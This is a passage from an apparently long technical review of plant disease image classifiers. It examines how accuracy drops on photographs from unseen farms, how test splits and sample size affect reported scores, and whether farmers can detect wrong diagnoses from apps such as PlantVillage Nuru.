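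Wrong labels are unlikely to explain Shibuya's results, because experts infected the plants themselves and grew them in isolation to prevent second infections. But the photographs from the other farms may have been harder to diagnose, which would lower any model's score. The pest study largely rules out this explanation for its own drop. Wayama and colleagues pooled the images from all the farms and divided the pool in two ways, at random for the same-farm version and by farm for the other, with the same number of test images in each. If the photographs from the held-out farms had been impossible to classify, the same-farm score would have been lower too.

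Part of the problem may be that the images of some diseases came from only one farm. In Shibuya's cucumber set, this was true of three of the ten classes, which supplied 36% of the training images. A network could identify these classes by recognizing the farm instead of the disease. In the strawberry set, every class came from at least five farms, and the drop was the smallest of the four crops. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the strawberry task also had the fewest classes.

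The background seems to be only a small part of what images from the same farm share. Saikawa and colleagues trained a second network to cut out the leaf and correct the brightness, and accuracy on other farms rose from 40.3% to 52.5%. When Shibuya tried a similar method on the larger collection, accuracy rose by 2.2 points for cucumber, fell by 1.8 for strawberry and barely changed for the other two crops. Correcting for the distance between camera and leaf added one or two points. Shibuya concluded that the loss in accuracy comes from many small causes.

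A model can score well on unseen farms. Wayama and colleagues used 334,314 images from 27 farms for their final system, which reached 91.0% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.885 on fields that contributed no training images. This result can't be compared directly with the 36.5% in the table, because they also used larger images, isolated the leaf or fruit, and merged the classes for pests that growers treat the same way. In a separate experiment, merging classes alone raised accuracy on cucumber from 78.6% to 84.6%.

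### How a same-farm test can favour the wrong model

Two of the Hosei studies show that some models' scores are inflated more than others', so inflated scores may not be reliable for choosing between models.

In *A comparable study*, Suwa, Cap and colleagues (2019) worked with wide-angle photographs of cucumber plants, each showing many overlapping leaves. The task was to find every leaf and say whether it was healthy or diseased. They took 963 photographs from several farms and held out a random tenth for testing. They also collected 51 photographs from other farms.

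Suwa and colleagues compared an end-to-end detector, which finds and diagnoses the leaves in one step, with a two-stage system, which finds the leaves and then passes each one to a separate classifier. They trained one version of that classifier on leaves cut from the same training photographs, and another on a larger set that included single-leaf images from a research centre. The table shows the F1 score for diseased leaves with two detection networks, SSD512 and Faster R-CNN.

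| System | Same farms | Unseen farms |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 84.1%, 81.5% | 4.4%, 6.2% |
| Two-stage, same training photographs | 79.1%, 77.7% | 17.4%, 15.9% |
| Two-stage, with extra leaf images | 73.2%, 75.1% | 33.4%, 38.9% |

The ranking on unseen farms is the exact reverse of that on the same farms. Someone who ran only the same-farm test would have concluded that the extra leaf images did harm, although they roughly doubled the score on unseen farms.

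The end-to-end system would be dangerous in use because it missed most diseased leaves. With SSD512, it found 35.5% of the leaves on the unseen farms and, judging by its precision and recall, labeled about 95% of those as healthy. It correctly identified only about 23 of the 1,009 diseased leaves. The two-stage systems used the same networks to find leaves, so they also missed most of the diseased ones.

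*Towards Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Hard-sample Re-mining Strategy* (Cap, Fukuda and colleagues, 2023) compared five models on photographs of single cucumber leaves. The scores are micro-averaged F1, which pools all images instead of giving each class equal weight.

| Model | Same farms | Other farms |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy-or-diseased classifier, then detector | 99.57% | 65.92% |
| Detector | 99.54% | 72.40% |
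| Classifier (EfficientNetV2) | 99.30% | 65.16% |
| Detector retrained on its false alarms | 99.22% | 75.30% |
| Detector retrained on selected false alarms | 97.00% | 80.00% |

The model with the lowest same-farm score did best on other farms, and the one with the highest same-farm score came second to last there. The tomato model with the lowest same-farm score (97.09%), the detector retrained on selected false alarms, also scored highest on other farms (88.15%).

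### Effective sample size

A test on unseen farms can still mislead if it covers only a few farms. Suppose a model is tested on k farms with m images from each. Let a be its accuracy across all farms, and let r be the correlation between its results on two images from the same farm. If r is 0, the result on one image doesn't help predict the result on another from that farm, and if r is 1, the model gets either all of a farm's images right or none.

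Each result is 1 (right) or 0 (wrong), with variance a(1 − a). The total for one farm has m such variances and m(m − 1) covariances of r·a(1 − a) each. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the farm's average:

a(1 − a) × [1 + (m − 1)r] / m

Averaging over k farms divides this by k. The result is the same as for a test with this many independent images:

n_eff = km / [1 + (m − 1)r]

With r = 0.2, 1,000 images from five farms count as 1,000/40.8, or about 25, independent images. The table shows other ways to collect the images, with the standard error for a model that is 90% accurate.

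| Farms | Images per farm | Total images | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 25 | 6.1 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 25 | 6.0 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 208 | 2.1 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 556 | 1.3 points |

Collecting ten times as many images from the same five farms would add almost nothing, because the effective sample size can never exceed k/r. The value of 0.2 for r is only an illustration, and anyone with results from several farms can estimate r from how much accuracy varies between them. The formula also assumes that the farms are a random sample of those where people will use the model, which may not be true of experiment stations and farms that volunteer.

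The pest study's 12,223 test cases came from at most 26 of its 27 farms, since at least one farm supplied training images. With r = 0.2, the formula gives an effective sample size of at most 130, so the standard error of the 91.0% result is at least 2.5 points. If the test cases were independent, it would be about 0.3 points.

A random split inflates the score and also hides this uncertainty. In the bark study, the standard deviation of accuracy across five rounds of testing was 2.7 points when whole trees were held out, but only 0.2 points when images were split at random.

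GlobalWheat-WILDS, a wheat benchmark from outside the Hosei group, accounts for both problems. It is part of *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, and requires a model to find every wheat head in overhead photographs from 12 countries. The training and test images come from different countries, a stricter separation than different farms. The score is an average over sessions, each covering one place, time and sensor, so a session with thousands of images counts no more than one with a few dozen.

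### When a same-farm test is appropriate

A grower might install a fixed camera in one greenhouse and train a model on images from that camera. The model will only be used there, with the familiar background and light, so a test on unseen farms would measure an ability the model doesn't need and probably underestimate its performance. Wayama and colleagues accept that the right way to split the images depends on the model's purpose.

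When data are collected over time, a random split is too easy a test, because the model will be used on future days and not on gaps between past ones. A better test trains on earlier dates and tests on later ones, preferably in another season. In *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan*, which covers two crops, a random forest given the year as an input was better than simple trend lines at filling in a missing year but not at forecasting. When one year at a time was held out, its typical error was 0.141 tonnes per hectare, compared with 0.243 for a trend line fitted to each crop. When each year was forecast from earlier ones, its error was 0.333, slightly worse than the trend lines' 0.317.

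Unseen-farm tests can also be hard to interpret because diseases are unevenly spread across farms. Holding out a farm may remove every training example of a disease. In the second collection that Kang studied, with images from 24 Korean farms, splitting by farm left only 72.6% of test images with a matching combination of crop, plant part and condition in the training set. A low score on such a test could mean that the model doesn't transfer to new farms, or just that the training set had no examples of the disease. Wayama and colleagues left four classes out of their final test because all the images of those classes came from the training farms. That makes the score easier to interpret, but the test doesn't measure how well the model recognises those classes on a new farm.

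## Whether better data and larger models close the gap

Researchers have proposed three ways to make models work on photographs from outside the collection they were trained on. Mohanty and colleagues, whose model's accuracy fell to about 31% on web images, expected a larger and more varied dataset to be enough to raise accuracy substantially. Noyan, who found that eight border pixels often reveal the label, argues that researchers have to plan their collections to avoid such clues, because a bigger collection can contain more of them. In recent studies of vision-language models, which learn from images and text, researchers credit broad pretraining on web data with making a model more robust before anyone trains it on leaf images.

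### Adding more images

Krishna and colleagues more than doubled PlantDoc by adding their web images, and accuracy rose from 73.31% to 80.19%. Part of the rise probably comes from an easier test, because the test images also seem to have come from the combined collection. The model trained on PlantDoc alone scored 76.77% on the web images, so it would have scored about 75% on a proportional mix of PlantDoc and web images. That leaves a gain of about five points from the extra training images, measured on photographs from the same kinds of sources as the training images.

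The Hosei group's tests on other farms are more informative. With Wayama and colleagues' collection from 27 farms, a model identified pests in new fields with 91.0% accuracy. With Shibuya's collection, which was also very large, accuracy for cucumber diseases was only 61.7%. The tasks and systems differed, so this comparison can't show what caused the difference in accuracy. But it fits Noyan's argument, since some of Shibuya's cucumber classes came from a single farm, and more photographs from that farm would not help a model distinguish signs of the disease from features of the farm.

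### AgriPath: training data against model type

*AgriPath* (Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia, 2026) reports an experiment that varied both the training data and the model. The researchers combined 12 public collections, marked each image as laboratory or field, and drew a more balanced subset of 28,482 images in 65 classes, each pairing a crop with a condition. They trained each model on all the training images, on the laboratory images alone and on the field images alone.

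The models were of three types:

- ResNet-50 is a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet.
- CLIP and SigLIP are contrastive vision-language models. Each has one encoder for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption produce similar vectors. Mooraj and colleagues left the image encoder unchanged and trained only a final layer to classify leaves.
- SmolVLM and Qwen2.5-VL are generative vision-language models, which write their answers in words. Mooraj and colleagues adapted them by training a relatively small set of added weights.

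The table shows macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Trained on both: laboratory test | Trained on both: field test | Laboratory only: laboratory test | Laboratory only: field test | Field only: laboratory test | Field only: field test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.2 | 70.3 | 96.8 | 4.5 | 13.3 | 73.7 |
| SigLIP | 93.2 | 73.7 | 95.0 | 14.0 | 19.6 | 75.8 |
| CLIP | 95.6 | 75.2 | 95.9 | 10.8 | 17.4 | 77.5 |
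| SmolVLM-500M | 92.8 | 70.6 | 94.4 | 18.3 | 10.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.8 | 74.6 | 88.0 | 23.4 | 15.8 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.0 | 78.7 | 94.1 | 25.2 | 20.3 | 75.1 |

(An expanded version of the paper has slightly different field scores. After laboratory-only training they are 4.3 for ResNet-50 and 24.6 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and after training on both they are 69.9 and 78.4.)

The collapse after laboratory-only training is partly an artefact of missing classes. The laboratory images come from PlantVillage, with 38 classes, and two smaller collections with four rice classes and three olive classes. They cover at most 45 of the 65 classes, so at least 20 classes have only field images. A network trained only on laboratory images has no examples of these classes and will normally score zero on each. Olives and oranges have no field images, which leaves at most 61 classes in the field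 test. Even if a network recognised every class it was trained on, its field score could be no higher than 41/61, or about 67%. The real limit is lower, because the network assigns images from the missing classes to other classes, which reduces the precision of those classes.

ResNet-50's 4.5 is an almost complete failure even against a limit of 67. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 25.2 is more than a third of what was attainable, so it transferred better than the raw drop from 94.1 suggests. But because it is a generative model that answers in words, it could in principle get around the missing classes by naming a rice disease for which it had no labelled example. Some of its lead over ResNet-50 may come from its vocabulary rather than from greater robustness to field conditions.

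Pretraining supplies useful visual features. CLIP matched ResNet-50 on the combined test set (91.1 against 91.0), although Mooraj and colleagues trained only about 50,000 of its 427 million weights. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's combined score fell only from 90.5 to 89.8 when they left its image encoder unchanged and adapted just the language part. But CLIP dropped to 10.8 on field images when its final layer was trained on laboratory images alone, so good features don't prevent a classifier from relying on cues that work only in the laboratory.

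Adding field images to the training set improved field performance much more than changing the model did. It raised ResNet-50's field score from 4.5 to 70.3, while replacing ResNet-50 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B without adding field images raised the score to 25.2. When the training set included both lab and field images, changing the model added only about eight points.

Newer convolutional networks narrow that lead further. The expanded version of *AgriPath* includes ConvNeXt-Tiny, which has 28 million weights. Trained on field images alone, it scored 73.4 to 80.0 on the field test, depending on training settings. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with about 300 times as many weights, scored 75.1. Without field images, ConvNeXt-Tiny scored at most 7.6, so large pretrained models have a clear advantage only when field images are missing from training.

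None of these field scores estimates performance on new farms, because the training and test images come from the same 12 collections. Some classes also have only laboratory images or only field images, so a model trained on both kinds of image can use the background to rule out some classes, as in Ferentinos's mixed collection.

### Potato leaves and CLIP

Benabbas, Brahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis*, report the best result for broad pretraining. They trained seven networks on PlantVillage's 2,152 potato images, which show healthy leaves, early blight or late blight. They then tested the networks on 945 images from other sources: 224 from a diagnosis app called Farmy, 94 from Africa, 346 from Peru and 281 from the internet.

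They also tested two versions of CLIP zero-shot, without training them on any leaf images. They wrote six descriptions for each class, such as a leaf with "concentric brown spots surrounded by yellow halos" for early blight. CLIP's text encoder turned each description into a vector, and its image encoder did the same for each photograph. The predicted class was the one whose descriptions were most similar overall to the photograph.

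| Model | Weights | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 32.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 million | 33.7 |
| InceptionV3 | 23.8 million | 32.3 |
| ResNet50 | 25.5 million | 30.2 |
| Swin-T | 28 million | 35.2 |
| Swin-S | 50 million | 52.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | 86 million | 47.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 61.4 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32, zero-shot | 149 million | 56.6 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16, zero-shot | 149 million | 66.3 |

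The expected score for random guessing depends on the mix of classes in the test set. The first three models listed, all convolutional networks, scored about the same as random guessing.

Benabbas and colleagues attribute the transformers' better results to attention, the mechanism that relates distant parts of an image, but Swin-T is also a transformer and scored only 35.2. Network size fits the results at least as well, because every trained network with fewer than 30 million weights scored close to chance and every larger one scored well above it. Neither explanation is well established, because Tian and colleagues found little difference between networks in the field.

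CLIP's five-point lead in macro-F1 over the best trained network, ViT-B/16, is also uncertain. ViT-B/16 had the higher AUROC (0.87–0.89 against 0.80), so it was better at ranking images by how likely they were to belong to a class. Its lower macro-F1 may partly reflect a prevalence shift. Healthy leaves make up 7% of the training images but 28% of the test images, so the network may have classified too few leaves as healthy. Correcting its outputs for prevalence might remove CLIP's lead. Benabbas and colleagues also don't mention using separate images to choose the wording of the descriptions. If they adjusted the wording using the test images, CLIP's score is too high.

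In *AgriPath*, a larger version of CLIP scored only 14.3 without training on leaves. This conflicts less with the potato result than it seems to, because random guessing among AgriPath's 65 classes scores 1.3. CLIP scored eleven times as high as guessing there and about twice as high as guessing on the potato images.

The two studies also gave CLIP different text. Mooraj and colleagues used only crop and disease names, in phrases such as "a photo of a potato leaf with early blight". Benabbas and colleagues described the symptoms and limited the choice to potato conditions. The descriptions may have helped, because CLIP learned from web captions, where "brown spots" is probably much more common than the name of any leaf disease. Neither study separates the effect of the wording from that of the number of classes. Researchers could do so by running CLIP on AgriPath's potato images alone, first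 with names and then with descriptions.

### Domain adaptation with unlabelled field images

Farmers can supply photographs more easily than expert diagnoses. Unsupervised domain adaptation takes advantage of this by training on labelled images from one setting and unlabelled images from another. Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *From Laboratory to Field*, developed a method of this kind called MSUN. It uses PlantVillage for the labelled images and works as follows:

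1. A pretrained ResNet-50 turns each image into a grid of features. Four branches with different combinations of filters then summarise the grid, so that the network captures both small details and the whole leaf.
2. The classifier gives every unlabelled image provisional shares, such as 70% scab and 30% rust.
3. For each disease, the program compares the average features of the laboratory images with those of the unlabelled images. An unlabelled image counts in proportion to its provisional share for that disease. The program repeats this for each branch and adds up the distances to get a penalty, d.
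4. A second penalty, the entropy H, discourages undecided answers. For one image it is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of each class. With two classes, shares of 50% and 50% cost 0.69, and shares of 90% and 10% cost 0.33.
5. The program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss, L + λd + γH, where L is the ordinary loss on the labelled laboratory images. It then returns to step 2 with the improved network. The factor λ starts at 0 and rises towards 1, because the first provisional shares are unreliable.

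Wu and colleagues compared MSUN with a ResNet-50 trained only on the labelled images.

| Target images | Classes | Guessing | Without adaptation | MSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlantDoc, single leaves | 27 | 3.7% | 30.78% | 56.06% |
| Apple | 3 | 33.3% | 39.27% | 72.31% |
| Tomato | 5 | 20% | 21.46% | 50.58% |
| Maize | 4 | 25% | 75.96% | 96.78% |

On the first three sets, adaptation added 25 to 33 points without training on any field labels. The maize result is unreliable. Its images are probably from the maize collection that turned out to consist mostly of PlantVillage copies, since both collections have exactly 4,188 images. The 96.78% also doesn't fit MSUN's results for the four maize classes, which average 89.7%.

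The tomato average hides a serious failure on late blight. MSUN raised the share of Septoria leaf spot images it recognised from 6.36% to 80.79%, but the share for late blight rose only from 1.25% to 3.28%. This is probably because the method depends on its own provisional labels. If the network initially mistakes almost all late blight for other diseases, step 3 pulls those images towards the wrong diseases and step 4 makes the network more confident in the mistake. The divergence between the two settings can be low despite this mismatch.

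MSUN also assumes that both settings have the same list of diseases, so it can't learn a disease that PlantVillage lacks. Somebody would have to gather photographs and retrain the network for each new setting. Wu and colleagues appear to have tested the network on the same unlabelled images they used for adaptation. They also chose γ from eight candidate values, and if they compared these by accuracy on the test images, the scores are somewhat inflated.

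### Few-shot learning with a handful of field labels

Few-shot learning uses a few labelled examples from the new setting. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *From laboratory to field*, applied it to field images of nine crops in 43 categories. Training uses many small tasks drawn from another image collection, each with a few classes, a few labelled examples of each class and some further images to classify. The network learns features that let it classify an image by comparing it with the examples. For new classes, the user supplies new examples.

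Yang and colleagues trained networks on several image collections, including PlantVillage and photographs of birds, cars, flowers and insect pests. After training on the pest images, their best method was 63.95% accurate with one labelled example per disease and 80.13% with five. The pest images have no disease labels, but they show leaves and stems outdoors, in light similar to that of the disease photographs. Accuracy was higher when the training collection was more similar to the disease images. When the two were very different, training on several collections worked better than training on one. Varied images can therefore help even if their labels are unrelated to the task.

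Each test task has only a few classes, commonly five, so the 80.13% doesn't show how well the method would choose among all 43 categories. The labelled examples also came from the same collection as the test images, so some may show the same field. Even so, the gain of 16 points from four more examples per disease suggests that a little expert labelling can help a lot.

### The mixture-of-experts result on PlantDoc

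The 68% transfer score that *GreenAid* cites for a modified vision transformer comes from *Plant disease classification in the wild using vision transformers* (Salman, Muhammad and Han, 2025). The model is a mixture of experts, in which a vision transformer first turns the image into features. A gating network then selects three of ten small classifiers, the "experts", and combines their answers, weighting each by how relevant it rates that expert. Training adds penalties for experts that learn the same features and for a gating network that always selects the same experts.

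Salman and colleagues trained the model on 100 or 200 PlantVillage images per class and tested it on part of PlantDoc. They cleaned the test images by removing irrelevant pictures, such as fruit, and splitting composites that showed several diseases.

| Model | 100 training images per class | 200 training images per class |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 28% | 43% |
| Standard vision transformer | 30% | 48% |
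| Ensemble of three convolutional networks | 41% | 51% |
| Mixture of experts with penalties | 49% | 68% |

Doubling the number of laboratory images helped about as much as the new design. The standard transformer with 200 images per class scored almost the same as the mixture of experts with 100. Adding more laboratory images may not keep helping, since both training sets were small and Salman and colleagues had selected the images for variety.

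A mixture of experts apparently trained on PlantDoc scored 74%, only six points more than the 68% scored by the one trained on PlantVillage. Much of the remaining error may therefore come from difficult images or wrong labels in PlantDoc. But the model's accuracy depended strongly on the size of the penalties, and it is unclear whether Salman and colleagues tuned them on PlantVillage or PlantDoc images. If they used PlantDoc, the 68% would be too high.

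### General-purpose models without crop training

If pretraining alone were enough, a general-purpose model should be able to diagnose a leaf without any training on crop diseases. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score in *AgriPath* depended heavily on how Mooraj and colleagues asked the question:

| Question | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Name the crop and disease | 2.2 |
| Choose from the full list of 65 classes | 10.6 |
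| Choose from four classes | 66.9 |

Some of the failures on the open question came from the format, since the program could not match about 30% of the answers to any class. Choosing from four classes is also much easier than making a diagnosis. Mooraj and colleagues picked the three wrong options at random from the other 64 classes. Because ten of the classes in the set are tomato classes, all three wrong options for a tomato image are from other crops 63% of the time, and the model then only has to recognise a tomato leaf. A harder multiple-choice test would use similar-looking diseases of the same crop as the wrong options.

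*A Dual-Side Synergistic LoRA Framework* (Zhang and Feng, 2026) cites similarly weak results for two older models. Without crop training, accuracy on 30 diseases was 28.40% for Qwen-VL-Chat and 24.50% for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The paper also cites evaluations in which GPT-4o, given no examples, did substantially worse than models adapted to the task. All of these models are more than a year old, and most are small, so the scores don't show how well the strongest general models of late 2026 can diagnose crops.

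Newer agricultural benchmarks often test more than recognition. MIRAGE, for example, evaluates how models seek information and converse with agricultural experts. Mooraj and colleagues point out that such tests assume reliable visual understanding. A model that misreads the photograph might still give a good answer based on the user's description of the problem. Researchers could check this by asking the same questions without the image.

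Zhang and Feng's own results are much higher. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on up to 50,841 samples from CDDM, a crop disease collection that they describe as field images. The model was 98.8% accurate on held-out CDDM images and 96.0% accurate on PlantVillage. But the PlantVillage result shows transfer from field to laboratory images, which was also the easier direction in Ferentinos's tests, and farmers need the opposite. In *AgriPath*, the same base model trained on field images scored only 20.3 on laboratory images. Classes missing from AgriPath's field images probably explain part of that difference, and overlap between CDDM and PlantVillage could explain some of it.

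Pretraining data are another possible source of leakage. PlantVillage has been public for about a decade, and PlantDoc's photographs came from the web, so web pretraining data may include the test images, perhaps with text naming the disease. The low scores without crop training suggest that Qwen2.5-VL had not memorised the labels in a form it could use. But its image encoder could still work better on photographs from its pretraining data, which would make the model seem more robust after training on laboratory leaves.

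Neither Mooraj and colleagues nor Benabbas and colleagues report a search for such overlap. Benabbas and colleagues could partly check for it by comparing CLIP's score on the 281 internet images with its score on the 224 app photographs, which are less likely to have been in its training data. The most reliable test would use photographs taken after the model's training data were collected and kept offline until the test.

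### Which approach suits which crop

Mohanty and colleagues correctly predicted that more varied data would raise accuracy substantially. But the results also support Noyan, because the improvement depends on which images researchers add. Some of the gain from field images in *AgriPath* came from classes that had no laboratory images. Thousands more PlantVillage photographs would not have helped a model recognise those classes. Researchers need to plan collections that cover every disease with images from several farms.

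The case for planned field data is strongest for crops with many similar diseases, such as tomato. Without adaptation, Wu and colleagues' PlantVillage model did about as well as guessing on tomato, and after adaptation it still missed almost all late blight. Unlabelled photographs are useful when the disease list is complete and the model already recognises some cases of each disease. For a disease that is new or that the model almost always misses, even five expert-labelled examples may help more than a large unlabelled set.

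Broad pretraining helps most when field images are scarce and the crop has only a few conditions that are easy to describe. On potatoes, CLIP did about twice as well as guessing, even though it was not trained on any leaves. It still missed about a third of the cases in the average class, so pretraining reduced the need for field data but did not remove it.

It is still unclear whether pretraining reduces the number of farms a dataset has to cover. Mooraj and colleagues compared data and models but did not hold out whole farms. The Hosei group held out farms, but the tests described here did not include vision-language models.

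## When the farmer cannot check the diagnosis

Models still misdiagnose many unfamiliar photographs, even with varied training data or broad pretraining. A wrong diagnosis does less harm if the farmer notices the mistake before acting on it. Farmers can check a diagnosis if they have evidence besides the answer itself that helps them tell whether it is right. Such evidence could come from six sources.

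| Source | How it could reveal a mistake | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | The answer conflicts with what the farmer knows about the plant | Enough skill to rule out the disease named |
| Later outcome | The treatment fails, or the harvest shows another disease | Time, and a way to exclude other causes |
| Stated confidence | The app reports that it is unsure | Lower confidence for wrong answers than for right ones |
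| Explanation | A description or heat map doesn't fit the plant | Explanations that look different when the answer is wrong |
| Second opinion | An extension officer or expert disagrees | A more reliable person within reach |
| Laboratory test | The test finds a different pathogen, or none | A laboratory, money and time |

### The PlantVillage Nuru study

PlantVillage Nuru, the phone app based on Ramcharan and colleagues' cassava detector, is free and works without an internet connection. The user points the phone at the plant's leaves one at a time, then the app gives an overall diagnosis and advice. Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2020) compared the app with its intended users in *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*. They declared no commercial or financial conflicts, but several had helped develop the app's model.

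The team first checked the accuracy of the experts whose diagnoses would be the reference standard for the app. Two experts examined 75 plants for mosaic and brown streak, the two main viral diseases, and the team tested the same plants for the viruses' genetic material. The experts' diagnoses matched the laboratory results on 95% of plants for mosaic and 81% for brown streak. They missed 9 of the 44 plants infected with brown streak viruses, mainly because infected plants can show few or no symptoms. The team didn't compare the app with the laboratory results, so the app's scores measure agreement with experts.

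For the main comparison, ten experts agreed on a diagnosis for each of 170 leaf photographs from a Tanzanian farm. Sixty people, ten in each of six groups, saw every photograph on a projector for 15 seconds and wrote down a diagnosis. The app diagnosed the same photographs from a laptop screen.

| Group or app version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Researchers trained in cassava diseases | 86% |
| Nuru, June 2020 (five phones) | 65% |
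| Trained extension officers | 49% |
| Nuru, March 2018 (four phones) | 40% |
| Untrained extension officers | 32% |
| Trained farmers | 23% |
| Untrained researchers | 21% |
| Untrained farmers | 12% |

(The abstract gives ranges of 40–58% for extension officers and 18–31% for farmers, which don't match these averages.)

The 2018 version scored 30–54%, depending on the phone, and the 2020 version scored 62–68%. Brown streak appeared alone in 69 of the 170 photographs, so a person who always wrote "brown streak" would have scored 41%, more than either group of farmers. The set apparently contained no healthy leaves, so the test didn't measure false alarms.

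In a separate field test, experts chose 50 plants: 15 with mosaic, 15 with brown streak, 15 with green mite damage and five without symptoms. The app diagnosed six leaves on each plant, one at a time. It was right for 59% of leaves on plants with mosaic, 21% on plants with brown streak, 56% on plants with mite damage and 90% on plants without symptoms. Some of the misses were unavoidable, because not every leaf of a sick plant shows symptoms. Brown streak usually shows on the lower leaves and mite damage on the upper ones.

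With three upper and three lower leaves combined, the app correctly diagnosed 93% of plants with mosaic, 93% with mite damage and 73% with brown streak, but each figure comes from only 15 plants. The abstract gives a range of 74–88%.

The improvement may also bring more false alarms. A plant seems to have counted as correctly diagnosed if the app was right about any one of its six leaves, since six independent tries with a 21% chance each would succeed at least once 76% of the time, close to the 73% reported. Under the same rule, a healthy plant would be flagged if the app wrongly saw disease in any one leaf. If the app is right about 90% of leaves on healthy plants and its errors are independent, it would wrongly flag 47% of those plants. Where most plants are healthy, most alarms could then be false. Farmers control both viruses partly by pulling up infected plants, so a false alarm could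 lead them to destroy a healthy one.

### Whether users can catch the app's errors

On these photographs, a farmer who accepted every answer from the 2020 app would be right far more often than one who relied on their own judgement. But the same scores suggest farmers couldn't tell which of the app's answers to reject.

Suppose there are five possible diagnoses and the app is right 65% of the time. Suppose also that the user's mistakes are independent of the app's and spread evenly over the four wrong answers. The table shows how likely the app is to be right when the user agrees with it and when the user disagrees.

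| User | User's own accuracy | App right when they agree | App right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained farmer | 23% | 69% | 64% |
| Trained extension officer | 49% | 88% | 52% |
| Trained researcher | 86% | 98% | 21% |

When a farmer disagrees, the chance that the app is right falls only from 65% to 64%. When an officer disagrees, that is a useful warning, but the app is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Only the researcher should normally overrule the app. Real users may be even less able to catch errors, because people and apps probably confuse some of the same lookalike diseases.

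Training might make users better at checking a diagnosis. Mrisho and colleagues trained 30 extension officers and 50 farmers in western Kenya. The officers' average on the picture test rose from 34.9% to 49.9%, but the farmers' average rose only from 29.9% to 31.2%, an increase that could be due to chance. Half of each group then spent two weeks inspecting 100 plants with Nuru. The officers' average barely changed, from 49.9% to 50.5%. Mrisho and colleagues call this a slight increase in their abstract, but it was far from statistically significant. Using Nuru for longer than two weeks might teach users more.

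### Why errors might persist

These results support part of a more general argument:

1. Farmers mostly ask for a diagnosis when they don't know the answer.
2. A wrong diagnosis looks the same as a right one.
3. The crop's response comes late and has many possible causes.
4. Therefore, many wrong diagnoses go unnoticed, and the errors persist.

The picture test supports the claim that many farmers don't know the answer. Some farmers may use an app only to confirm what they already believe, and they would be better able to notice a mistake. But the plants that puzzle a farmer are probably harder to diagnose than plants picked at random, so the app may be less accurate on the questions people actually ask.

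An app's design can affect how easily users recognise a wrong answer. Plantix, another diagnosis app, ranks possible diagnoses by their softmax shares and asks the user to confirm or reject the result, according to *Biotic Yield Losses in the Southern Amazon, Brazil*. The ranked list shows users that other diagnoses are possible, but confirmation from a user who can't recognise the disease is weak evidence that the app was right.

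A crop's response to treatment can mislead a farmer about whether the diagnosis was right. Suppose an app mistakes a nutrient shortage for a fungal disease. The farmer sprays a fungicide but also fertilises the field as usual, and when the new leaves are green, the spray seems to have worked. In another field, the diagnosis is right but rain washes the fungicide off, so the app seems to have been wrong. Cassava brown streak can also damage the roots, which a farmer may see only at harvest. By then, cuttings from infected plants may already be growing as the next crop.

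The conclusion holds only where the other ways of checking the diagnosis also fail. It also concerns farmers working alone, since a developer could find the errors by asking experts to diagnose a sample of the same plants.

### Knowledge of the crop

Farmers know much more about their plants than a picture test can measure, because they can turn a leaf over, look at neighbouring plants and remember last month's weather. Even experts, when shown pictures of single leaves from the field test, identified brown streak on only 74% of leaves from plants that experts had diagnosed with it in the field. Farmers therefore probably do better in their own fields than the 12–23% they scored on pictures. Still, most of their answers were wrong, although all the farmers tested had grown cassava for at least five years.

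Farmers can catch some errors. *Quantifying the reliability gap in cross-domain plant disease classification* (Xiang, Shi and Zhu, 2026) shows two mistakes that a network trained on PlantVillage made with almost 100% confidence. The network labelled a potato leaf with late blight as tomato late blight, and a maize leaf with gray leaf spot as northern leaf blight. A potato grower would notice the first mistake immediately, but a maize grower would have to know how the two leaf diseases differ to notice the second. An app that asks which crop the farmer is growing removes the errors that farmers catch most easily, so a larger share of the remaining errors will be hard to notice.

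### Diseases that share a treatment

A wrong diagnosis does no harm if the farmer would do the same thing anyway. The potato leaf is an example, because the same organism causes late blight in potato and tomato. Confusing cassava mosaic with brown streak may also matter little, since farmers manage both by removing infected plants and choosing healthy cuttings. It would matter if the farmer then bought a variety that resists only one of the two diseases.

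In *A resource-efficient framework for plant disease classification*, Natij, El Karch and colleagues (2026) built this idea into the labels. They merged the 115 disease classes of PlantWildV2, a collection of photographs taken outside the laboratory, into 11 groups based on the type of pathogen and how growers manage it. A plant pathology expert reviewed the groups. They report that their best model chose the right group 87.52% of the time, though their results for each group imply about 86.5%. Always choosing the largest group, fungal leaf diseases, would be right 36% of the time.

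The same kind of model scored 86.54% on 19 groups based on similar appearance. Grouping by treatment therefore made the task only slightly easier than grouping by appearance, but it made the answers more useful for choosing what to do.

Grouping diseases by treatment doesn't remove the need to check the diagnosis. The model still put about one image in eight in the wrong group, even though the test images came from the same collection as the training images. There was also no group for healthy leaves, so the test couldn't measure how often the model would recommend treating a healthy plant. Nor does grouping help a farmer when the model misses the disease, and the cassava detector's main failure in the field was overlooking diseased leaflets.

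### Descriptions and heat maps

An explanation could help a farmer who can't name a disease but can compare a description with a plant. Benabbas and colleagues propose this for CLIP, which matches a photograph to written descriptions. They give two examples, both potato leaves with early blight. CLIP diagnosed one correctly, and the closest description mentioned brown circular lesions. It classified the other as healthy, and the closest description mentioned "no signs of infection". They suggest that a farmer reading the second description would see that it didn't match the plant.

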